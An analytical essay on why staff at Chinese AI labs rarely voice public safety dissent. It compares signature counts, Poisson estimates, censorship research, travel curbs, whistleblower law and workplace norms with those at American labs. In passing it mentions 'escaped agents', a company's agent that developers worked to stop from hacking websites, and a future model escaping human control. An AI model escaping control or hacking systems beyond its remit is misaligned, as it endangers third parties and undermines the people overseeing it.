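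### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The four biggest employers account for 1,116 of the 1,134 signatures on the saved list. Most of the other 18 came from start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, and no Chinese employer has turned up among them. The absence of xAI struck thezvi as conspicuous, but two days later the count had reached 1,273, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) included xAI among the signatories' employers. It names no Chinese company.

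By that first evening, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Even at the lowest of these rates, 3,000 Chinese lab employees would have supplied about 58 signatures, so the shortfall is too large to be due to chance.

The letter's design, though, can explain why no one at a Chinese lab signed it. It is addressed to the US government and backed by two American non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and there is no sign that anyone circulated it at Moonshot or DeepSeek. A Chinese engineer who signed would have been petitioning a foreign government about a race it wants China to lose. Some of the public comments would not have reassured that engineer. Alex Zhao of OpenAI wrote that an arms race with China was a much larger threat than competition between American labs, and his colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United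 States to keep its edge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, was more welcoming. He hoped that people in China and America would discover that those in the other country also wanted to slow down.

### The arithmetic

For individual acts of dissent, a simple model gives a sense of scale. The expected number of cases is

*λ* = staff × yearly rate per person × years.

If cases are rare, independent of each other and equally likely at any time, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−*λ*).

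This estimate covers two years and assumes that 3,000 people work on frontier models at the six Chinese labs, which is a guess. It uses two invented rates of dissent to show how much the result depends on the rate. At 2 dissenters per 1,000 staff a year, *λ* is 12 and the chance of none is about 0.000006, so silence would be extraordinary. At 0.1 per 1,000, *λ* is 0.6 and the chance of none is about 0.55, so silence would be slightly more likely than not.

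The counts above allow a better guess. January 2024 to early December 2026 is about 2.9 years, so OpenAI's nine named dissenters among 10,473 staff come to 0.30 dissenters per 1,000 staff a year. The other rates use the same calculation.

| Comparison group | Dissenters per 1,000 staff a year | Expected among 3,000 staff in two years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.31 | 1.9 | 0.16 |
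| OpenAI | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.13 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| All three together | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.24 |

At the combined American rate, there would be a roughly one in four chance of finding no cases in 6,000 staff-years, so their absence is not very surprising. It rules out, at the 95 percent level, only rates above about 0.5 per 1,000 staff a year, and all three American labs are below that. The absence of dissent at a single company is even weaker evidence. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up from 223 on the first five a year earlier. The author count is only a proxy for research staff, but at the combined American rate, a group of that size would have about an 85 percent chance of going two years without a dissenter.

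Two features of the American headcounts, however, suggest that we should expect more Chinese dissent. OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller in 2024 than in July 2026, so dividing by the later headcount understates their rates of dissent. If average staff over the period was half the final number, the combined rate doubles and the chance of seeing no Chinese dissent falls to about 0.06. The American totals also include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, whereas the 3,000 is meant to cover people who work on models. If only half the American staff were technical and nearly all the dissenters came from that half, the rate doubles again, *λ* is 5.7 and the chance of none is about 0.003. Both halvings are guesses, but both are plausible, and together they make the lack of Chinese dissent surprising when it otherwise would not be.

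If only half of all Chinese acts of dissent would leave a findable trace, every expected number in the table halves, and the combined figure gives a 49 percent chance of finding none. Under this model, a reasonable range for that chance runs from well under 1 percent to about 50 percent, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

### Why safety-minded companies have more dissenters

The three labs with the most dissenters are unusual employers. ABC15 notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI citing concerns about governance. A company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals attracts applicants who already worry about AI, and they are the most likely to object later.

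The signatures show some of this movement. Fortune named Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov among the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. In July 2026 all three signed "Pacing the Frontier" as Anthropic employees, as did Leike, Saunders and Ziegler. Fortune (2024) took Leike's move in May 2024 as a sign that a visible commitment to safety was becoming a way to win scarce talent. According to Budongjing, the former employees in the interviews had known about the danger from the start, and some had joined because of it, but they later lost trust in the companies.

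This recruitment doesn't produce a steady flow of complaints. Nolan observes that before Coxon, most public criticism from departing staff was directed at OpenAI, and Anthropic had largely escaped it. People who care about safety may stay quiet for years if they think their employer is handling it better than anyone else would. But they still work there, and a few bad months can turn several of them into dissenters at once.

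Dissent is even more concentrated within the companies, where most of the 18 named dissenters worked on safety, alignment or governance. Coxon is the clearest exception, because he trained models to be more capable. Counting only him, the rate across the three labs would be about 0.013 dissenters per 1,000 staff a year. At that rate, there would be a 92 percent chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 staff at Chinese labs over two years.

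The amount of dissent to expect therefore depends on the comparison group. The lack of public dissent from Chinese labs looks odd compared with a lab that has spent years hiring people who fear AI, but it is close to what one would expect anywhere from engineers who came to build models. The second comparison rests on a single person, but it is probably more apt because none of the six Chinese labs was founded by people who left another lab over safety. It still leaves open why Chinese labs have fewer of the kind of people who dissent, and the reason may be specific to China.

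### Why dissenters come in groups

The Poisson model treats each act as independent, but the American cases plainly are not. Eight of the 18 people spoke between April and June 2024, and another eight in September and October 2026. Only Adler and Sharma spoke outside those two periods, and according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), Sharma left in a week when safety researchers were leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic.

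The order of events in September 2026 suggests that people were partly following each other. Within about a day of Coxon's thread, Hubinger, Marks and Turner had all said he was right about what researchers believe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says the thread prompted many others to sound the alarm. People were probably also reacting to the same events. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Clark was not reacting to Coxon, but both men had lived through the same months of escaped agents and faster models.

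People speak out more easily once they know that colleagues agree with them. Google and OpenAI staff made this point in their February letter on military AI. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a similar reason for signing "Pacing the Frontier", which he said helped to establish common knowledge.

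Grouping weakens the inference from silence. If each first act starts a group of *m* cases on average, the expected number of independent episodes is *λ*/*m*, and the chance of seeing no cases rises to e^(−*λ*/*m*). The 18 American cases fall into roughly four episodes, so *m* is about 4.5. The 1.4 cases expected among Chinese staff become about 0.3 episodes, and the chance of seeing none rises from 0.24 to 0.73. Even if the rate were four times as high, as it would be after both corrections for headcount, the chance would still be about 0.28.

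The silence at six Chinese labs may have a shared cause, such as the law, the job market or the fact that nobody has gone first, so the labs are not six separate pieces of evidence. The record could also change within a week if one person spoke out.

### Comparing Chinese labs with Meta and xAI

Someone who favors an explanation specific to China could accept most of this and reply that the gap remains in a fairer comparison. Meta and xAI did not recruit people by promising caution. If even they have more dissent than DeepSeek or Alibaba, safety-minded hiring can't fully explain the difference.

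The counts only partly support this reply. Chinese labs do not differ from Meta and xAI in named resignations over catastrophic risk, since none of them has had any. The superintelligence statement shows no difference either. The evidence of dissent at xAI consists of two anonymous former employees and an unknown number of late signatures on a letter. An unverified comment by someone claiming to work at a Chinese lab is weaker evidence, but not much weaker.

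Meta provides better evidence of a gap. Sixty-two of its staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, and several added comments that amount to criticism of the industry. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety-testing platform, wrote that technical controls and governance were not on track to be ready, and compared facing a superintelligence to a chess game that people would lose. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager, complained that the industry had no credible plans for controlling such systems. Walker Smith, a data engineer, wanted an end to the race. No named employee of a Chinese lab has published similar comments.

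They did have cover, because Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the same letter and added a worried comment. Nobody is known to have offered staff at Chinese labs an equivalent letter, with a founder's name at the top and a request addressed to Beijing. Fear may also explain some of the silence at Meta, so the company is not a clean example of a workplace where people are free to speak but have little to say. Transformer describes how Meta enforced an arbitration clause that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book criticizing the company.

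The counts support a gap between Meta and the Chinese labs in signing and commenting, but not in resigning or leaking. That gap comes almost entirely from one American letter, which Chinese staff had little reason to sign and may never have seen. The gap is reason enough to consider a specifically Chinese explanation, but it doesn't show that one is needed.

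## Judging the political risk of speaking out

Fear of the state is the obvious explanation for the Chinese silence, but stated that loosely it could explain any silence. A version that evidence could count against is that some people inside the labs worry about catastrophic risk and stay quiet because they expect punishment from the authorities, or from an employer anxious about the authorities. This explanation fails if people in the labs aren't worried, or if they are worried but stay quiet only because they fear missing out on their next job, in which case the cause is the job market.

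No employee of a Chinese AI lab is known to have lost a job, an account or their freedom for warning about catastrophic risk. But we would see no such cases whether employees had no reason to fear punishment or were all too afraid to speak out. The evidence therefore has to come from people who spoke about other dangers, from the rules on travel and censorship, and from the few near-misses at the labs.

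### What a critic would risk

A researcher who published a safety complaint would most likely face a conversation with a manager, which takes the company little effort and leaves no trace. The next most likely consequence is that the platform would remove the post or the account, because the state makes platforms police their users. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that the authorities can fine or close a site that fails to censor, and that a single site may employ up to 1,000 censors.

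The next most likely consequence is a police summons. Police can also detain someone without trial for up to ten days for spreading rumours that disturb public order. Travel limits are a less likely punishment for speech, although many senior AI staff already face them regardless of what they say. Prosecution is the least likely consequence and by far the worst, since even the vague offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" can bring up to five years in prison.

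This order is a judgement, because nobody has tested it by publicly attacking a Chinese lab over safety. But each consequence has a documented precedent in another field.

| Cost | Who imposes it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from the employer | Managers | A Wuhan hospital questioned Li Wenliang, a doctor, about a message on a new virus (2019) |
| Deleted post or closed account | Platforms and companies | Hu Ling's letter about overtime disappeared from Huawei's internal board (2019) |
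| Police summons | Local police | Li Wenliang had to sign a reprimand (2020) |
| Travel limits | Ministries, border officials, sometimes employers | The chief executive of the AI company Manus could not leave China during a dispute over its sale (2026) |
| Arrest or prosecution | Police and prosecutors | Police arrested Chen Guojiang, who organised food-delivery riders (2019 and 2021) |

Chen Guojiang's case comes closest to Chinese tech companies. He was first arrested after strikes, and again after he exposed scandals at Ele.me, a delivery platform owned by Alibaba, according to Kris Li's commentary for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center. But Chen had organised delivery riders who could stop work in the street. An AI researcher has no such following, and officials would probably treat a valued engineer more gently than a courier.

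Leaking information would be riskier than voicing an opinion. Under Chinese criminal law, passing trade secrets to a foreign organisation is punishable by up to five years in prison, and more in serious cases. The laws on state secrets and espionage are so broad that an engineer can't be sure in advance whether a training log counts as protected information.

### Travel limits on AI staff

On 1 March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States. Later that month *The Information* reported that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had taken the passports of key research staff. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes the order to the Chinese government. But The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid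 AI security concerns* says nobody had confirmed whether it came from management or the state, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it covered.

The controls then spread to other companies. In March 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving the country while they looked into Meta's purchase of the company, according to *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing by the Japanese export control centre CISTEC. Two months later Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun to require strategically important AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Ghosh (2026) noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that this report relied on anonymous sources and that Reuters could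 not immediately verify it. In The Next Web's account, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now covered some restricted people's spouses and children, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, adds that those affected include founders of well-known start-ups and heads of companies in strategic fields. The requirement was not a blanket ban, and Bloomberg could not establish whether it applied to every restricted person's family. Officials planned to lengthen the list over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report.

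Alongside these informal controls, a new regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Under Article 4, ministries may stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens have violated technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum term for such a ban, though it caps other kinds at three years. Under Article 6, the authorities must give the person written reasons and ways to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

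As written, the regulation is narrower than it may look from abroad. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) stress that it requires an actual violation and doesn't allow exit bans merely because of a person's occupation or employer. They also distinguish a formal ban from an employer's own arrangements for approving trips and keeping documents. But the approvals that Bloomberg describes seem to depend on a person's job, so they must have some other basis, which nobody has published. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the offences in the regulation "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

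None of these reports connects a travel limit to anything a researcher said about safety. According to all of them, officials want to keep technology and talent from reaching the United States. The limits still affect dissent indirectly. Josh Engels and Joe Benton left their American employers for METR within days of each other, but a senior DeepSeek researcher might need permission to leave the country to make the same move. Hirschman expected people who cannot leave to complain more, since complaint is their only remaining option. That holds only if complaining is safe, and officials can easily make it unsafe by refusing permission for a conference trip or a daughter's term abroad.

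The regulation could also apply to someone who reported a safety concern abroad. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether remote access or even a conversation could amount to sending controlled technology overseas. An employee who explained to METR how a dangerous model had been trained would have to ask the same thing.

Still, the known travel limits mostly affect founders, executives and top researchers. An ordinary engineer in their twenties is probably not on any list, so the travel rules do little to explain their silence.

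### Which posts censors remove

King and his colleagues tested whether Chinese censors delete whatever criticises the authorities, as outsiders often assume. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors had read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics of high, medium or low political sensitivity, from the artist Ai Weiwei to the one-child policy to a popular video game. The researchers collected 3,674,698 posts and chose 127,283 of them at random for closer analysis.

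The researchers compared two theories of censorship. If censors want to protect the state's image, they should delete posts that criticize the state. If they want to prevent collective action, they should delete posts about events that could bring people together outside official control, even posts that praise the government. Discussion of most topics comes in bursts triggered by events, so the researchers could compare how much censors deleted on a topic during a burst and at other times.

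According to Lantern, an online collection of findings from censorship research, the share of deleted posts rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts of posts about events with potential for collective action, such as protests. It fell by 1 point during bursts about government policy and by 4 points during bursts about other news. Censors removed about 80 percent of posts on collective-action events, whether the posts supported or attacked the state, and about 10 percent of posts on other topics.

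This method missed posts that a site had blocked before they appeared, so King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran a field experiment, described in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, on 100 social media sites, including 97 of the country's top blogging sites. PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* reports that their assistants opened 200 accounts and wrote 1,200 unique posts. The researchers decided at random which kind of post each account would submit. They also set up their own website inside China and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it properly. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

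The experiment confirmed the earlier result. Two-thirds of the sites held some posts for automatic review by keyword matching, but this worked badly and human censors corrected its mistakes afterwards. In the end, sites published criticism of the state and even of top leaders, but removed posts about real-world events that might lead to collective action.

For AI researchers, this suggests that one person's essay may survive where a joint letter would not. Liu Shengyu's essay, which stayed online, fits this pattern because it drew a large audience but nobody could join or sign it. A letter signed by 300 people at four labs would match the 2013 definition of what censors target, which is people who "join together to express themselves collectively" at the prompting of someone other than the government. At the 2011 rates, the letter would have about an 80 percent chance of deletion and the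 essay about 10 percent.

The field experiment weakens that prediction because it found that purely online collective action did not trigger censorship. A petition signed on a website might count as such action. If it is equally likely to count or not, the letter's chance of deletion falls to about 45 percent. That is still several times the essay's, but it means the theory doesn't rule out a letter. The risk would rise if the signatories threatened to stop work or arranged to meet.

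Later research casts more doubt on the claim that Chinese censors tolerate criticism than on the claim that they suppress organising. *Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that the evidence for the collective-action theory is compelling but finds that the theory cannot explain the full range of censorship decisions. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the uncensored criticism in the 2011 data concerned policies on which the government had invited comment. The government has not invited lab employees to comment on whether their employers are reckless, so the tolerance seen in that data may not extend to them.

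The data are also old. In September 2013 China's highest court made it easier to prosecute people for defamatory posts that spread widely, and platforms must now verify users' identities. In September 2025 the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against content that stirred up hostility or excessive pessimism. A forecast that AI will kill everyone within a decade could plausibly count as excessive pessimism, even if no crowd gathered in response.

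Another limit, more important for the labs, is that King and his colleagues tracked what happened to posts, not to the people who wrote them. Liu's essay could have stayed online while his manager or the police spoke to him about it, and no study of deletions would detect that.

### Li Wenliang's warning

When Chinese people talk about a professional who suffered for giving a warning, they usually mean Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital. On 30 December 2019, Li told a private WeChat group of former classmates that seven people from a local seafood market had caught SARS. He soon corrected himself, saying it was a coronavirus and doctors had not yet identified the strain. He asked the group not to pass the message on, but screenshots spread within hours.

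His hospital questioned him the next day. On 3 January 2020 the police called him in and had him sign a statement saying he had made untrue comments and seriously disturbed public order. He went back to work, caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February. In March, after an investigation ordered by the central government, the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family, and two officers faced disciplinary action. In April the authorities named him a martyr.

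Li gave a small professional group a roughly correct warning, and the police summoned him within four days. He had not criticised the government, spoken to the press or organised anyone. An engineer who tells former classmates on WeChat about an alarming training run can't assume that the group will stay private or that good intentions will protect them.

The official pardon is less reassuring than it might seem, because it came after Li's death, when the epidemic had already proved him right. Someone who warns that a future model may escape human control cannot expect such proof in time for it to help, and may never get it if safeguards prevent the disaster.

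In other ways Li's case is a poor comparison for AI. His message concerned an emergency in one city, where frightened people might have rushed to hospitals or shops, and local officials had their own reasons to hide it. Most American dissenters have made general predictions about where AI is heading, which Chinese police have much less reason to treat as rumours. A post claiming that a company's AI agent had broken into a hospital's computers last night would be more like Li's. His case therefore implies more risk for an insider who discloses a specific incident than for one who writes an essay about superintelligence.

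Li's case also supports only a limited claim about how severe the punishment is, because he kept his job and faced no charge. But whether such a reprimand would silence a researcher depends on what they expect beforehand, and nobody who gets a call from the police knows that they will only have to sign a reprimand.

### Legal protection in China, California and the European Union

Chinese law does protect some insiders. Under the Work Safety Law, employees may criticise or report their company's safety failings, and the company may not cut their pay or dismiss them for it. A 2018 reward scheme pays up to 300,000 yuan for reports of serious hazards, and rules from 2020 deal specifically with reports by a company's own staff. In September 2019, a few months before Li's warning, the State Council told regulators to set up systems for "whistleblowers", with generous rewards and strict protection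 for insiders who report serious violations or major risks.

These rules were written for mines, factories and building sites. The Work Safety Law also covers newer industries, so an engineer who reported faulty wiring in Alibaba's data centre should have protection. The same provisions would be hard to apply to a model that helps strangers design a pathogen, because the law deals with accidents in a company's own operations.

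Rules on technology are more relevant to AI risk but offer less protection. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep the informant's identity confidential. The 2023 measures on generative AI let users complain to the authorities about services that break the rules. Neither expressly forbids a lab to retaliate against an employee. A DeepSeek engineer who told the internet regulator about a dangerous model would therefore have a lawful channel and some confidentiality, but no clear defence if the company found out.

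Legal protection for American whistleblowers also had gaps until recently. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important law for staff at frontier companies. The section protects employees who report a violation of law to the government or inside the company. An employee who reported that a model could help build biological weapons would be protected only if the company had also broken a law.

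California partly closed that gap with SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. The law protects staff at frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who trained models and posted his warning on X, would have met neither condition.

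The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects more people, covering nearly anyone who learns of a breach through their work. Since August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when an official report has brought no action or the danger is imminent.

| | China | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Workplace hazards; network security and rule-breaking AI services, with weaker protection | Violations of law; catastrophic risk from frontier models | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
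| Who has protection from retaliation | Employees who report workplace hazards | Employees generally for violations of law; risk staff for catastrophic risk | Nearly anyone who learns of the breach through work |
| Does it cover going public? | No clear protection | Not under these two laws | Yes, under certain conditions |

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a bipartisan US federal bill that would protect reports of substantial dangers even if the company had broken no law. It too would exclude disclosures to the press and probably warnings about highly speculative harms.

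Most of the American dissent since 2024 consisted of public letters, posts and resignation statements, which these whistleblower protections largely don't cover. Better American whistleblower law can therefore explain only a small part of the difference in public dissent, although it may explain more of the difference in confidential reports, which outsiders rarely see. Chinese and American insiders differ more in the risk they face from the state than in their legal protection against employers.

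### Discussing a danger and accusing an employer

The main objection to the fear explanation is that Chinese officials discuss loss of control themselves, so the subject is not taboo. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and its AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, also addresses loss of control. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed a statement against building superintelligence and still runs his company. Chen Deli predicted social upheaval at an event that the government organised.

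Fear could still explain the lack of public dissent even if researchers can safely discuss AI risks. A researcher can repeat an official concern about loss of control without accusing anyone, but public safety dissent usually involves criticising an employer, organising colleagues or calling for a slowdown, all of which are riskier. These acts should be considered separately from discussion, though the evidence of risk is stronger for some than for others.

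The political risk is greatest for organising. The censorship studies and the arrests of Chen Guojiang suggest that Chinese authorities react to people who bring others together, even over grievances that have nothing to do with overthrowing the state.

The evidence on the risk of criticizing an employer is mixed. Criticizing a private company is not the same as criticizing the party, and the anonymous Pangu letter accused Huawei at length. Criticizing DeepSeek may be riskier. The Decoder reports that its founder is invited to meet the country's leaders and that local governments have built its models into their systems, so criticism of its safety record could seem aimed at those officials too.

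Calls for a slowdown go against the government's wish to catch up with America, yet Zhang signed one without any visible penalty. As a chief executive, he has more standing than a junior engineer, and the statement was international and did not mention China. Still, his example makes it hard to argue that the position itself is forbidden.

Political risk is therefore a good explanation for why staff at different Chinese labs have not published a joint letter and why nobody has given safety documents to foreign reporters. It is a much weaker explanation for the lack of individual essays. Liu published his under a traceable identity and it stayed online, so a colleague with more serious concerns could have done the same, at least without naming the employer.

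The lack of anonymous warnings also counts somewhat against fear of punishment as the explanation. If dozens of people at Chinese labs were alarmed about safety and only that fear held them back, one might expect a few to post anonymously on GitHub, as the Pangu author did. The closest example is one unverified comment on an American newsletter. Anonymity may protect people less when few others know the secret. Many engineers might know that a team had copied another company's model, but perhaps only five know what an agent did during one training run. That could explain the lack of leaks, though an anonymous statement of general alarm would reveal very little about its author.

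American employees have also faced risks in speaking out. LawAI explains that OpenAI's exit agreements would have barred departing staff from criticising the company for life, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI promised to drop the terms, but LawAI points out that the law that allowed the company to propose them had not changed. Staff who disclose trade secrets can also be sued or even criminally charged, unless they are reporting a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, has said that the company had earlier formally warned him for sharing a memo about its poor security with the board. OpenAI disputed his account of why it dismissed him.

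The risk therefore differs between the two countries in degree, including the size and likelihood of the possible loss and whether the critic can escape it by changing employer. An American dissenter risks money, a job and perhaps a lawsuit, while a Chinese one risks most of that, also faces a small and unknown chance of a police summons or worse, and may not be able to leave the country. Even a small chance can matter. Six of the 13 signatories of *A Right to Warn* withheld their names although they had no police to fear, and they belonged to the small minority willing to sign at all.

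## Judging the role of careers and workplace norms

Someone at a Chinese lab who had nothing to fear from the police might still have reasons to keep quiet. They could lose a job, a reference, a degree or shares if they complained publicly. They might also feel that it isn't a researcher's business to judge what AI will do to society. If careers and norms are the cause, most lab staff would stay silent even if the state took no interest in what they said. The explanation fails if American researchers face much the same pressures and speak out anyway, or if the norm itself turns out to reflect fear of the state.

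### What foreign visitors heard in spring 2026

Most of the evidence about workplace norms comes from a nine-day tour of Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen that a group of American and British writers and AI researchers began at the end of April 2026. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, estimates that they spoke to researchers from about 85 percent of the leading Chinese labs. He met staff from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance's Seed team, among others.

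The labs were also the hosts, which limited what the visitors could learn. Lingua Sinica, whose writer was on the trip, notes that the visitors generally met only a few people at each company, who wanted to make a good impression, and that the conference rooms were unsuitable for sensitive questions. The *Beijing News* quoted an anonymous participant who called the visit a good opportunity to spread Chinese models' influence overseas. A Chinese commentary translated by Sinocism cites foreigners' "I just returned from China" posts as a sign that Chinese AI is overturning their assumptions.

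Some of the talk was less formal, and White, in *Eight Days in China*, describes many of the conversations as discreet. Xu attributes nothing to a particular lab, so a reader can't tell whether a remark came from DeepSeek or MiniMax. The travellers' accounts also do little to confirm each other, because the writers were often in the same room hearing the same answer.

### Whose job it is to worry about AI

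Xu found that few young researchers thought much about what their work would do to society. Under the heading "No Philosopher Kings", he reports that they all wanted AI to be safe but believed their government should and could take care of it. He calls this division of labour Confucian in some ways but attributes it mostly to the political system. An American researcher who worries about AI can post on X, go on a podcast or lobby a legislator, but rank-and-file researchers in China have no comparable way to influence policy. Xu therefore asks why they would waste time and energy on the question.

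Under this argument, researchers may stay quiet even if they aren't afraid, because they think speaking up would achieve nothing. They may never start worrying, since people who can't affect an outcome have little reason to form an opinion about it.

Nathan Lambert gives a similar account in Interconnects. Researchers saw their role as building the best model, and philosophical questions about AI struck them as a category error. One of them cited the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China while lawyers run America. The researchers also often dismissed the business side as not their problem, whereas Lambert's American colleagues seem obsessed with it.

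That shrug is some of the better evidence for a norm about roles, because giving an opinion about data suppliers carries little political danger. If researchers kept to their own subject only out of fear of the state, we would expect them to gossip freely about the industry. However, their employers may have told them not to discuss money with visitors. Lambert thinks American researchers, by contrast, get ahead by speaking up for their own work. He has heard that labs sometimes need to pay off a top researcher who keeps complaining that an idea was left out of the final model, though he isn't sure this is true. Researchers who are used to such disputes may find it easier to object over safety.

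Lambert's essay first attributed the researchers' reticence to "extreme humility" and said they didn't want to comment on issues they were not informed about. On 7 May he corrected this to say that they grew up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be structured and changed, although humility may still play a part. The new explanation is more political, but it doesn't depend on threats, because young researchers who learned at school to leave such questions to others would stay quiet without them.

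Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, goes further in *Mandate of AI* (2026). Wang considers it culturally essentialist to explain the lack of dissent by temperament, and instead describes an implicit social contract in which the state decides what the future should look like and companies build it. Under this contract, hard questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning are left to the state and the academic institutions it funds.

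Wang also doubts that the visitors heard what researchers really thought. When the group asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can, researchers at different labs gave the same answer, that AGI would arrive when AI could replace them. Xu heard little worry or melancholy in this and interpreted it as wonder at whether a machine could outdo its maker. Wang saw it as "the wisdom of what not to say", the safest reply to a group of Westerners who might write it down.

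Liu Shengyu's September essay gives some support to Wang's reading. Writing for Chinese readers, Liu was deeply melancholy about AI taking over his craft. One engineer's essay can't show how the others felt, but the visitors clearly didn't hear everything people in the labs thought about being replaced.

Xu's claim that researchers leave safety to the government is also too broad. Lingua Sinica met technicians who had spent months working out how to constrain AI agents before the internet regulator issued opinions on the subject. One developer said the main challenge was to stop the company's agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had built its own safety framework, based partly on METR's work. So researchers do treat safety as their job when it is an engineering problem. They seem to leave others to decide whether and how fast to build the technology, which is what most public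 safety dissent is about.

Chinese technology workers do speak up about some issues. In 2019 programmers used GitHub to campaign against "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, and named companies that imposed it. Hu Ling complained about overtime at Huawei, and the Pangu letter complained about dishonesty and unfair treatment. If a norm keeps workers quiet, it covers the social effects of the technology and not criticism of employers in general. That would fit the record fairly well, but so would the simpler possibility that engineers object to what bothers them, and that long hours bother them more than AI does.

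### Doctoral students on long internships

Many core contributors at Chinese labs are still students. According to Xu, most of the talented researchers he met with the title "intern" were PhD students. Their internships last one or two years and give them the same access to data, computing power and internal systems as full-time employees. Lambert writes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships.

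Labs and universities both have practical reasons for students to work at the labs. Labs told Xu that they prefer quick thinkers with fresh ideas because language models are too new for long experience to count for much. Universities lack the chips that ambitious students need, so professors are happy to send those students to labs that have them. The labs let students publish jointly with their universities, as Moonshot has done with Tsinghua University.

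This could expose public critics to risks that an OpenAI employee would not face. A student who criticized the lab might lose the internship, the papers needed for a degree and the chance of a permanent job. The supervisor might lose access to the lab's chips for other students, and would probably tell the student so. Short stays may matter too. An intern who leaves after a year has had less time to watch a company break its promises, or to feel responsible for them, than Coxon and Robinson, who had each spent at least three years at American labs before they resigned.

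Much of this is inference, because there is no known case of a supervisor or lab using such pressure over safety. Students also have less to lose in some respects. They are less likely to have a large shareholding or a family to support, and they can still return to academic work, although some told Lambert they now plan to stay in industry. Youth alone does not keep people quiet, since Coxon was 27 when he resigned.

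### Changing jobs and holding shares

Career fears should be weakest where another job is easy to find, as seems to be the case for Chinese AI researchers. They told Lambert that competition for talent was very similar to America's and that moving between labs was normal, often just to wherever the mood was best. In Beijing, a rival lab may be a short walk away. If Zhipu dismissed a good researcher for public criticism, another lab might well hire them, unless the criticism also put off every other lab.

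Being able to change jobs easily can also reduce complaint. In Hirschman's account, people with a good alternative tend to leave without arguing first. A worried researcher could move from Alibaba to a university and never say why. But if changing jobs is about as easy in America, it can't explain why Americans are more likely to speak out when they leave. The available destinations may matter more. Worried Americans have moved to Anthropic or METR. No Chinese frontier lab has made caution its selling point as Anthropic has, so a researcher who wants to change labs over safety has no obvious place to go.

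Non-compete clauses also give Chinese employers leverage over people who leave. The Labour Contract Law lets a company bar senior staff and others who know its secrets from joining a competitor for up to two years, provided it pays them monthly compensation. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids nearly all such clauses. A company can choose whether to enforce a clause, and it is less likely to waive one for someone who publicly attacks it on leaving. But the clauses don't restrict what people say. No Chinese lab is known to have used one against a safety critic, and if moving between labs is as common as Lambert heard, the labs can't be enforcing them very strictly.

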